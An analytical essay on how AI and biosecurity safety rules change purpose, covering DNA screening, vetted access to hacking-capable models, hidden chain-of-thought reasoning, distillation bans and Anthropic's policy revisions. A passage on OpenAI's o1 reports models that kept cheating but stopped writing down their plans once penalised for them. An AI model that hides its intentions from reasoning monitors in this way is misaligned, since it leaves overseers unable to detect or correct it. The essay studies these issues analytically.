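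Once companies had built their business around these rules, they had good reason to defend them. They already had the software, experts and paperwork, so a law based on existing practice would cost them little and their less careful competitors a lot. Franz presents this as an advantage and recommends "codifying what responsible companies are already doing voluntarily". The companies' incentive to defend the rules fits Pierson's argument about vested interests.

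A law would probably have required some check of sequences and customers anyway. Government advisers had recommended mandatory screening before the IGSC existed, and in 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church had proposed checking every order. The companies mainly contributed by showing that the checks were practical and by settling details that officials could not easily have worked out themselves.

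Their influence is easier to see in what the early rules left out. The founders of the IGSC sold genes, and both their protocol and the government's guidance focused on gene-length DNA. A 2007 study had already suggested that the government could intervene with oligo makers and the owners of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. American guidance did not cover either until 2023. Under the new policy, only new benchtop machines must refuse jobs that approved software has not cleared. In the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gronvall points out that many older machines are already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange these machines but do not have to, so older equipment can stay in use after the rule changes, as it did with export-grade encryption.

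Comparing orders with known dangers may be harder to replace than the threshold. It worked well when anything dangerous was likely to resemble something in a database, but AI can now design proteins with no close natural relative. NIST has been developing tests based on what a sequence does, and the 2026 policy lets NIST change the list and the method for everyone at once. The policy does not guarantee the money to do so, which worried the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy. He still called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

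Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in biology and AI have made gene-length screening insufficient as the only safeguard. They still want to extend screening, but say they will give it lower priority if it becomes less reliable than they had hoped. That is a useful promise from a funder, though companies and officials whose jobs depend on the rules may find it harder to make.

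### AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2

Developers of biological AI models have no protocol as specific as the one DNA companies use. In March 2024 a group of scientists who design proteins with AI published voluntary commitments, including a promise to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. Under these commitments, each developer decides how to release a model.

DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November 2024, six months after opening the restricted website. The code's licence forbids commercial use. Academics could apply for the weights, and Google decided whom to approve. The terms also forbid using AlphaFold 3's predictions to train a similar model, much as Meta's licence for Llama 2 protected Meta from competing language models.

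Scientists had wanted the code so that they could check the results and build on them, and these terms let academics do so. The terms also help show how much Isomorphic's business and biosecurity each mattered to DeepMind. If DeepMind had thought the model very dangerous, sending out the weights would have been its riskiest option, because an approved user might leak them, as somebody had leaked LLaMA. DeepMind sent them out anyway. Google's approval of each applicant may have had some safety value, but DeepMind held most firmly to the ban on commercial use, which protected Isomorphic.

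That restriction became less effective later in November, when a team at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that companies could use freely. Isomorphic still kept its next system in-house. A drug company can earn money from a better model without letting others use it, so free alternatives put less pressure on Isomorphic than they would on a company that sells access.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released the AI model Evo 2 with several partners in February 2025. They trained it on DNA from organisms across all the main branches of life, and it can predict the effects of mutations or write new sequences. The developers published the weights, the code and the training data. For safety reasons, they excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, so the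 model is much worse at working with those viruses.

This omission is better evidence of concern about safety than AlphaFold 3's licence, because it brought the developers no obvious income and made their model less useful to some vaccine researchers. In Commey's terms, a laboratory that gave no weight to harm would have had little reason to leave the data out. Nvidia, one of the partners, sells the chips that run such models and could benefit commercially from the open release, but that benefit did not depend on excluding dangerous viruses from the training data.

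Leaving out data also has a serious weakness, because anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing data. The omission makes misuse harder for someone without much skill or computing power, but it protects less against a capable laboratory.

### Why model releases have not followed the same path

Evo 2's developers had also left similar viruses out of the training data for the first Evo model, and the start-up EvolutionaryScale removed viral and toxin data before training the small protein model it published in 2024. These exclusions are the beginning of a norm, but a fairly weak one, because no law or funder requires them and developers have not agreed on which data to leave out or how to test whether the omission worked.

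DNA companies had advantages that model developers lack. Every sale lets a company check the customer again, and a government that funds research can tell scientists which companies to buy from. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep using them without asking permission. Funders could still attach conditions to grants for training these models, but the conditions wouldn't apply to companies like Isomorphic that use their own money.

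AlphaFold 3's remaining restrictions have lasted mainly because they suit one company's business. Excluding viral data has less commercial support, but any developer can easily do it, and it still allows the open release that scientists want. It is therefore more likely to become a common standard, especially if researchers can agree on how to measure its effect.

A newer measure would connect the models to DNA screening. Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without making the proteins less effective, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. The mark could help a DNA company work out where an unfamiliar sequence came from. So far it is a proof of concept, and a missing mark would prove nothing, since many tools would not add one. If DNA companies began to process marked orders faster, scientists would have a reason to prefer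 tools that add the mark, and developers to adopt it. Whoever controlled the mark would then have some control over which AI tools were convenient to use.

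## Government adoption: vetted access to AI models with hacking skills

The American government took 17 years to turn the DNA companies' voluntary checks into a condition of its research grants. It moved much faster with AI models that can break into computer systems. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and gave access only to organisations it had selected. Before the end of June, federal officials were reportedly approving OpenAI's customers one at a time. By October Google had its own list of approved users.

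### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named its vetted-access programme Project Glasswing. Its model, Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, this skill came directly from the model's general ability to understand and change complicated software. The company therefore could not sell the useful skill without the dangerous one, at least until it had built new safeguards. Anthropic said it restricted access to give defenders a head start.

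Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and promised up to $100 million in free use. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published 244 pages about the model's abilities and tests but announced no plan to release it commercially.

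The early results support the stated reason. By 2 June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is roughly 200 each in eight weeks. But the figure counts flaws found, and attackers can use a flaw until someone repairs it.

Mythos Preview's head start over other developers' models was short. On 7 May OpenAI offered approved cyber defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs in recent tests.

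### Was the model too expensive to release?

Another explanation for Glasswing is that Mythos Preview needed too much computing power to serve to everyone. A company short of processors might prefer 50 large customers to millions of small ones and describe the choice as a safety measure.

The price of Mythos Preview is some evidence that Anthropic had little capacity to run it. A job that read a million tokens of code and wrote 200,000 would have cost $50 on Mythos Preview. The same job costs $16 on Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. But a high price can also reflect strong demand and little competition. Anthropic also offered each of the first 50 partners free credits worth about $2 million, which would be strange if it were short of capacity.

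Later events are better evidence of whether cost was the main obstacle. If it had been, Anthropic would probably have relaxed the vetting as the model got cheaper. Mythos's price fell by 68% between April and November, but it is still available only to approved organisations. The public gets Claude Fable instead. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and that Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. The two should therefore cost about the same to run.

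In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it advertised as a cost-efficient alternative to large security models, and it also limited access to governments and trusted partners. Cost may well have kept Anthropic's first list short, but it doesn't explain why the vetting continued.

### The executive order and the Commerce directive

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asking AI companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models for testing. The order presented this as voluntary. Under one clause, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal publication,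 argued that the president could not have imposed such a requirement without a statute anyway.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version open to the public (Brennan Center, 2026). According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein, Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so it had to switch both models off for everyone. In the 1990s Netscape could obey the export rules by shipping a weaker browser abroad, but the 2026 directive covered Anthropic's more restricted version as well.

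The directive also affected who regained access first. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners for the software they looked after, and on the day of the executive order it had announced about 150 new ones in more than fifteen countries. The government added nationality as a criterion. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 in late June, with government approval, it began with a set of American organisations. *The Once and Future Fable 5* puts their number at more than 100 and complains that the public was still waiting for Fable. Both models were back by 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

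Some critics saw little factual basis for the shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the system as arbitrary and applied after the fact. One critic in the article suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for trying to limit the military's use of Claude, and that the model itself had not seriously alarmed them. The administration had been fighting the company since February and had tried to designate it a "supply chain risk".

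That suspicion is reasonable, but there was still some danger. Glasswing's partners had just used an earlier version of the same model to find thousands of serious flaws. Even the Center for American Progress, which is very hostile to the administration, accepts that another government might have acted similarly. But the directive fit the danger poorly. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a German hospital's security team.

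### GPT-5.6 Sol and the argument about licensing

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while the public still had no access to Fable. It had planned to give everyone access to the model, including Sol, the strongest of its three versions, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. On 8 July the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch.

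Anthropic's experience helps to explain why OpenAI agreed. Suppose OpenAI expected to wait 12 days if it cooperated, and thought that a refusal would bring a 19-day shutdown with probability $p$. If each lost day costs the same, waiting is the cheaper choice only when

$$19p > 12, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 63\%.$$

OpenAI could not have known either number at the time, and it lost less by waiting because some customers were using the model during the preview. Still, the calculation suggests that the company either thought a shutdown was quite likely or feared something worse, such as a longer ban or the loss of government contracts. If it expected officials to enforce their request, the request worked much like an order.

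Several analysts went further and called the arrangement licensing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, described it as a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner had earlier argued at the Center for American Progress, where he works, that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amounted to one. The criticism also came from people closer to the administration's politics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of OpenAI's launch that the voluntary programme was really involuntary. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calling an earlier White House intervention over Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

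In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which government and companies would work together to find and fix software flaws. People familiar with the plans told CNBC that officials would also decide which companies could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). An official replied that the White House does not approve releases and that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

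Conner's description fits the companies' behaviour better, since both Anthropic and OpenAI waited for the government's agreement before widening access. But the comparison with licensing makes the system sound more orderly than it was. A licence usually has published conditions, and a company that meets them can insist on getting one. The administration reportedly finished its framework for advanced models in early August but kept it secret. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. The first question in Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* is how anyone can tell whether a model is covered.

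The secrecy has mixed effects on how long the practice will last. A president could end it in a day, because no law would need repealing. But outsiders who have never seen a condition cannot point out that the reason for it no longer applies.

### Gemini 4 Argon

The period of vetted access can be very short, as Google's experience in the autumn shows. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and withheld it from the public. The first outside users were cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program, Google's equivalent of Glasswing. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google was still using early testers' feedback to adjust its safeguards and was taking part in the government's voluntary process.

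On 13 October, Google announced that Argon was "now available for everyone" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). "Everyone" meant developers and businesses that used Google's API, and subscribers to its paid plans (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, 2026). Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, welcomed it as a tool for everyday users. The delay had lasted 13 days, compared with nine months for GPT-2 in 2019.

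Google had apparently intended a short delay from the start. In its first announcement, it promised access for developers, businesses and consumers, and listed an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens. Anthropic had announced no comparable plan in April. Google also had less reason to wait, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling powerful models to the public, and customers could choose those instead while Google delayed.

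The public version of Argon still had cyber guardrails, the safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks, while Fairwind partners and Google's own teams could use a version without them. On the day Google opened Argon to the public, it also said it was adding hundreds of partners to the Fairwind vetting programme.

### One model in two versions

All three companies now sell models this way. The developer trains one model and gives the public a version that refuses certain requests. An organisation that wants fewer refusals applies to the developer, which checks who the organisation is and what it does. Approved organisations get looser safeguards but often more monitoring. Anthropic, for example, normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

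The safeguards affect some tasks much more than others. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference an ordinary scientist would hardly notice. For several tests of hacking and protein design, Anthropic reports only Mythos 5.2's scores, because Fable's safeguards interfere with the tasks.

OpenAI's two versions differ in more than their safeguards. Peterson says in *GPT-5.5-Cyber is here* that OpenAI gave the cyber version extra training for defensive work. In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, days after it delayed its next model, Astra, because tests had found critical hacking abilities. By November Anthropic was comparing its own models with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI had kept the two versions in its next generation.

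Vetted access is a good way to handle a dual-use skill. A student can get help with a programming exercise without getting a tool for attacking hospitals, and the hospitals' defenders can still have that tool. A developer that offers everyone the same version of a model must either refuse the defenders or help the attackers. Hugging Face's security team ran into this problem in July, when commercial models refused to analyse a real attack.

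Vetted access also creates a business. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models often refused many defenders' requests. Each refusal gives a security team a reason to apply for the less-restricted version, which the developer can charge for without training a new model from scratch. Anthropic has put Mythos 5.2 into a product called Claude Security. Fairwind serves government agencies, security partners and "a trusted group of Google Cloud customers", according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, so a company that wants access has a reason to buy its cloud computing from Google.

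Approved users can also build a business on their status. Peterson, who works for the security company Sophos, tells its customers in his article that membership of OpenAI's programme is improving Sophos's products. A security firm without approval would struggle to make the same claim. Firms that have passed the checks therefore have some reason to want them to continue, as the DNA companies did with screening.

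The arrangement also changes the developer's incentives. A company normally loses customers if its safeguards are overcautious, but one that sells both a public and a vetted version may move some of those customers to the vetted one instead. Complaints from paying customers are therefore a weaker check on the safeguards than they would otherwise be, though this is not evidence that any developer has made its public model refuse more than it should.

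### What the developers did not know

In 2020 OpenAI had to invite customers to find out what GPT-3 was good for. Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws in software, which made it obviously useful to banks, cloud companies and security firms, and Anthropic could set a high price for it.

The uncertainty in 2026 was mostly about how the developer could sell the model:

- Cost was unclear because nobody knew how quickly these models would become cheaper to run.
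- Liability was unclear because a developer could not be sure how far it would be responsible if a customer used the model to attack somebody.
- State permission was the least predictable. Anthropic lost access to its whole market for two models on 12 June, ten days after an order that promised no licensing.

A list of approved customers limits how much computing the developer must supply, identifies the people who could cause harm, and gives officials something to inspect. It is also useful against hackers, which was its original purpose.

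A rule that serves several purposes can survive the loss of any one of them. Vetting for Mythos continued after the model became much cheaper to run, or at least to buy. If the hacking danger also faded, perhaps because defenders had fixed most of the flaws such models can find, a developer might still keep its list of vetted users to reassure its lawyers and the government.

Strong competition works against vetted access. On 17 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, warned that the United States could lose the AI race by slowing itself with rules that other countries would ignore. If a downloadable model is also as good at hacking, vetting the users of an American one protects very little. General performance is only rough evidence of hacking ability,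 because a model can be excellent at office work but mediocre at breaking into networks.

### Signs that the norm is hardening

By early December 2026, vetted access had existed for only eight months, so it was too early to tell whether it was locked in. The following signs would help show whether it is.

| What to watch | What would suggest hardening | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
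| The delay before the public gets a model | Delays grow, or some models never reach the public in any form | About two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, then 12 days for GPT-5.6 and 13 for Argon |
| The models that vetting covers | Developers extend it to weaker models, or keep it for old ones | Anthropic's programme also covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and "future models" |
| Who approves users | Officials routinely choose customers, or Congress gives them the power to | The framework is secret, and the White House denies approving releases |
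| Income from approval | Approved versions cost more than the vetting adds, or come tied to other purchases | Fairwind's partners include Google Cloud customers |
| Reliance by outsiders | Insurers or large buyers demand that suppliers have approved access | Sophos advertises its membership |
| The response to open competitors | Vetting continues after anyone can download an equally good hacking model | Kimi K3 has narrowed the general gap |

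Delays before public release have become shorter, while vetting programmes have spread. The norm of keeping powerful models from the public therefore looks fairly weak, and companies have abandoned it whenever they could. The norm of selling two versions looks much stronger, since it lets a company serve both the public and the security industry and has lasted through several generations of models.

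Anthropic's reference to future models is the clearest sign of hardening so far. It sets up an approval process for models whose dangers nobody has measured, although Anthropic could still decide that a particular model doesn't need approval. Sonnet, the company's cheaper line, should provide an early test, because attackers will probably be able to download a model as good at hacking as Sonnet 5.5 well before they can download one as good as Mythos 5.2. Once they can download a match for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic will have to either remove it from the programme or find a new reason to keep it there.

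## How a safety rule comes to serve another purpose

Anthropic could find a new reason to vet Sonnet's users without changing its rules, so outsiders would have no new document to object to. Political scientists have described similar changes in pensions, elections and competition law, and their theory helps explain why a change in a rule's purpose is hard to notice.

### Four ways for a rule to change

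Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described five types of gradual change in 2005. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen keep four of them and define each by what happens to the old rule and whether anyone adds a new one. The first three examples below are theirs, and the last comes from *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015).

| Type | What happens | Example |
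|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Market institutions in China have gradually eroded state-controlled ones |
| Layering | People add new rules beside the old ones | European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, so they added voluntary ones |
| Drift | The rule stays the same, but a change in its surroundings alters its effect | Japan's ruling party neglected to give growing cities more seats in parliament |
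| Conversion | People use an unchanged rule for a new purpose | American companies used the Sherman Act of 1890, a law against business trusts, to hinder labour unions |

Drift and conversion change a rule's effect without changing its text, so critics have no new version to compare with the old one, as they would after displacement or layering. The American minimum wage drifts because Congress has not tied it to prices. If prices rise by 3% a year, a fixed wage loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. Employers who want a lower minimum can therefore get one by preventing a vote to raise it. The Sherman Act is an example of conversion. Congress had aimed it at trusts "in restraint of trade", but companies convinced federal courts that those words also covered organising a union.

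Export-grade encryption drifted too, because the code stayed the same while computers got faster. Repurposing a safety rule is conversion. Galvin and Hacker acknowledge that drift and conversion can happen together, because people who apply an outdated rule often reinterpret it. A safety rule can come to serve another purpose without anyone having bad intentions. Hacker and colleagues describe drift as the result of people deliberately holding a rule in place, but *Under the radar*, an article on institutional drift, explains how small deviations that people come to tolerate can transform an institution without anyone planning it.

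Mahoney and Thelen predict the type of change from whether a rule's defenders can block changes to it and how much discretion people have in applying it. Conversion is most likely when defenders have little power to block changes and people have wide discretion. A company's voluntary safety policy usually meets both conditions, since outsiders have no veto and the company interprets the policy itself. If the wording is precise, however, the company may have to rewrite the policy to use it for another purpose, and people will notice.

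### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. ChatGPT users saw only a summary of this reasoning. Developers who used the API paid for every reasoning token but did not get even the summary.

Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the one sentence in which OpenAI gave its reasons. The company had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". Willison, a software developer who was unhappy with the decision, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning.

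The monitoring argument is stronger than it may first appear. A model's reasoning can reveal plans to cheat, but only if the developer has not trained the model to hide them. If customers could read all of the reasoning, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model to keep it polite and harmless, and that training might also make it less honest. In March 2025 OpenAI's researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

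Still, OpenAI can monitor the reasoning without hiding it from customers. Hiding it protects monitoring only from the pressure that customers might create, and a company could try to resist that pressure.

Competitors did the opposite at first. DeepSeek showed all of R1's reasoning in January 2025, and Anthropic showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Users liked seeing where a model had misunderstood them. OpenAI responded that month with fuller summaries for its o3-mini model. But DeepSeek had also used R1's reasoning to train several smaller models, which became much better at mathematics. This supported Willison's guess about the commercial value of the text. In May 2025 Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries. Anthropic began summarising the longest reasoning of its new Claude 4 models, and told customers who needed the raw text to contact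 its sales team.

In August 2025, OpenAI itself released its gpt-oss models, which show their raw reasoning to anyone who runs them. It said it had not trained this reasoning to look acceptable, and advised developers not to show it directly to their users. OpenAI therefore treated a warning as enough for models weaker than the ones it sold. It kept hiding the reasoning of its stronger models, which are the ones competitors would most like to copy.

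That comparison suggests that competition explains much of the remaining secrecy, but it isn't conclusive. ChatGPT has a far larger audience than gpt-oss, so embarrassing reasoning there would create more pressure. OpenAI named both the safety and the commercial purpose on the first day, as it had in the GPT-4 report, so it didn't convert a safety rule into a commercial one. Outsiders can't tell whether the balance between the two purposes has shifted since, because the rule would look the same either way.

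### Bans on copying a model

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms contain a similar ban, as did Meta's licence for Llama 2. These began as ordinary commercial clauses, meant to stop competitors from training a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one, a technique called distillation.

The companies later described distillation as a security risk as well. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on its output. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It argued that a copy could have the original's dangerous skills without its safeguards. This is plausible, since a competitor can choose which answers to collect and has no reason to collect the refusals.

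But the clause fits that danger badly, because it depends on whether the new model competes. A start-up that trained a harmless translation service on Claude's output could break the clause, while a criminal who trained a small model for private use might not, though he would break other rules. A company concerned mainly with safety could permit distillation by developers who kept equivalent safeguards. The history of Meta's ban also suggests a commercial motive. In July 2024 Meta began to let developers train other models on Llama's output, provided that they began the new model's name with "Llama". DeepSeek's licence for R1 allowed distillation from the start.

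In this case the commercial purpose came first, and the more respectable safety purpose came later. A rule can shift from serving profit to serving safety as well as the reverse, and a commercial clause becomes harder to criticise once it has a security justification.

Restrictions by country can also serve both security and competitive purposes. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by businesses based in unsupported regions, including China, from using Claude, wherever they operated. It warned that governments in those regions could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies could use distillation to compete with American firms.

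The evidence for a security motive is stronger for the ownership rule than for the ban on copying, because the ownership rule cost Anthropic sales. One of its executives told the *Financial Times* that the loss would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A purely commercial company might accept that loss to slow a strong competitor, but the benefit would be uncertain and the loss immediate. Ownership is also a crude measure of danger, because the rule cuts off a Chinese-owned retailer in Singapore but may not stop a spy with an American shell company. The Commerce Department's directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the same weakness, since it sorted users by nationality.

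### Anthropic's safety policy, clause by clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company should have in place by the time a model has them. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks. They also compare the policy's versions, which shows what happened to individual clauses when Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026.

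| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses development and release | No commitment to pause |
| Careless competitors | In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency"; from the second version, whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards, and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead |
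| Theft of weights by governments | Strong protection required for later models | Strong protection recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace a junior researcher | Anthropic pursues its published goals, once AI doubles the pace of progress |
| Reporting | Reports mainly on individual models | An overall Risk Report every three to six months, including some unreleased models |

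The second row shows most clearly how a condition changed with competition. It began as an exception for a near-catastrophe, became an exception for an ordinary race, and then became the starting point.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not establish whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold, so the results were weak grounds for persuading others to act. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, and a RAND report had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent.

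Anthropic was also open about the role of competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its policy document, it justifies this on safety grounds, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

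OpenAI moved in a similar direction earlier. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it could release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if the risk was "high" or lower. Persuasion was one of the four kinds of risk it tracked. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion, saying it would handle that risk through other rules. It also added a clause that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. First, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the chance of severe harm. The clause resembles the second version of Anthropic's but has more conditions.

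Most of these changes are what Mahoney and Thelen call displacement or layering. Anthropic removed the pause commitment and added Risk Reports. Anyone can read the policy from before and after these changes, because Anthropic's website keeps the old versions, with marked-up comparisons for most of the recent ones.

An older, less visible problem was that many people understood the pause as an unconditional promise, while the exception was in a footnote. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had spoken of revising the policy as they learned more, but had never said they would follow it only if other companies did the same. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought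 the company had broken its word.

Some smaller changes are harder to classify. In May 2025, according to its log of revisions, Anthropic narrowed a security standard shortly before applying it for the first time that month. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a government from the threats it covered, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, but it made the standard easier to meet.

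A clarification in April 2026 mattered too. Readers had wondered whether the threshold for AI research meant that AI doubled researchers' productivity or doubled the pace of progress in AI. Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress. Suppose progress depends equally on research work and computing power, and grows with the square root of each. Doubling productivity alone would then multiply the pace by

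$$\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

On that assumption, a company could pass the threshold under one reading and still be well short of it under the other. Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach, though it was also the more natural reading of the original words.

### What METR could and could not publish

That threshold became important within months. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and wrote that exceeding two seemed plausible.

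The difference became known because METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, had read both versions. It calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

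On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In an earlier amendment, the company had said only that it might meet the threshold imminently.

On 5 November, METR published a second document, about how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster.

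A company that cared only about safety could have given that reason, because if faster AI research is dangerous, so is a guide to achieving it. But a company that cared only about its lead would want the same redactions. Commey's inequality therefore applies to evidence about a model as much as to the model itself. Withholding evidence has more serious consequences than withholding weights, because it removes part of what outsiders would use to judge the company's decision.

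METR had some protection. It could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, although readers still have to trust METR about what was withheld.

### When revision is learning

A rule can serve both safety and profit without anyone having corrupted it. A hospital that washes its instruments avoids both infections and lawsuits. Commercial value may even help a useful rule last, because nobody has to justify its cost to the finance department every year.

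Revising a safety policy can also be a sign that a company is paying attention. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company once finished them three days late. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The six-month rule is looser on paper, but a rushed test is of little use if it misses a dangerous ability.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, defends this attitude in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, and thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons but not hard to change policies in general. He says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy at the start if he had expected people to treat every later change with suspicion.

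The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires less of Anthropic after such an admission. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for AI research is some evidence that this change makes the company more willing to admit danger. But the dates also fit the critical view that Anthropic admitted the danger only once doing so required so little, and only after METR had questioned its August estimate.

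Anthropic has tightened some clauses since the rewrite. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic would have had little reason to give the trust these powers if it wanted only to escape its commitments. The latest version, 3.4, took effect in July, according to Anthropic.

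Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. Their judgment of the two documents seems right, but in the next rewrite the same argument would justify dropping any commitment that had become expensive.

### Questions that separate the readings

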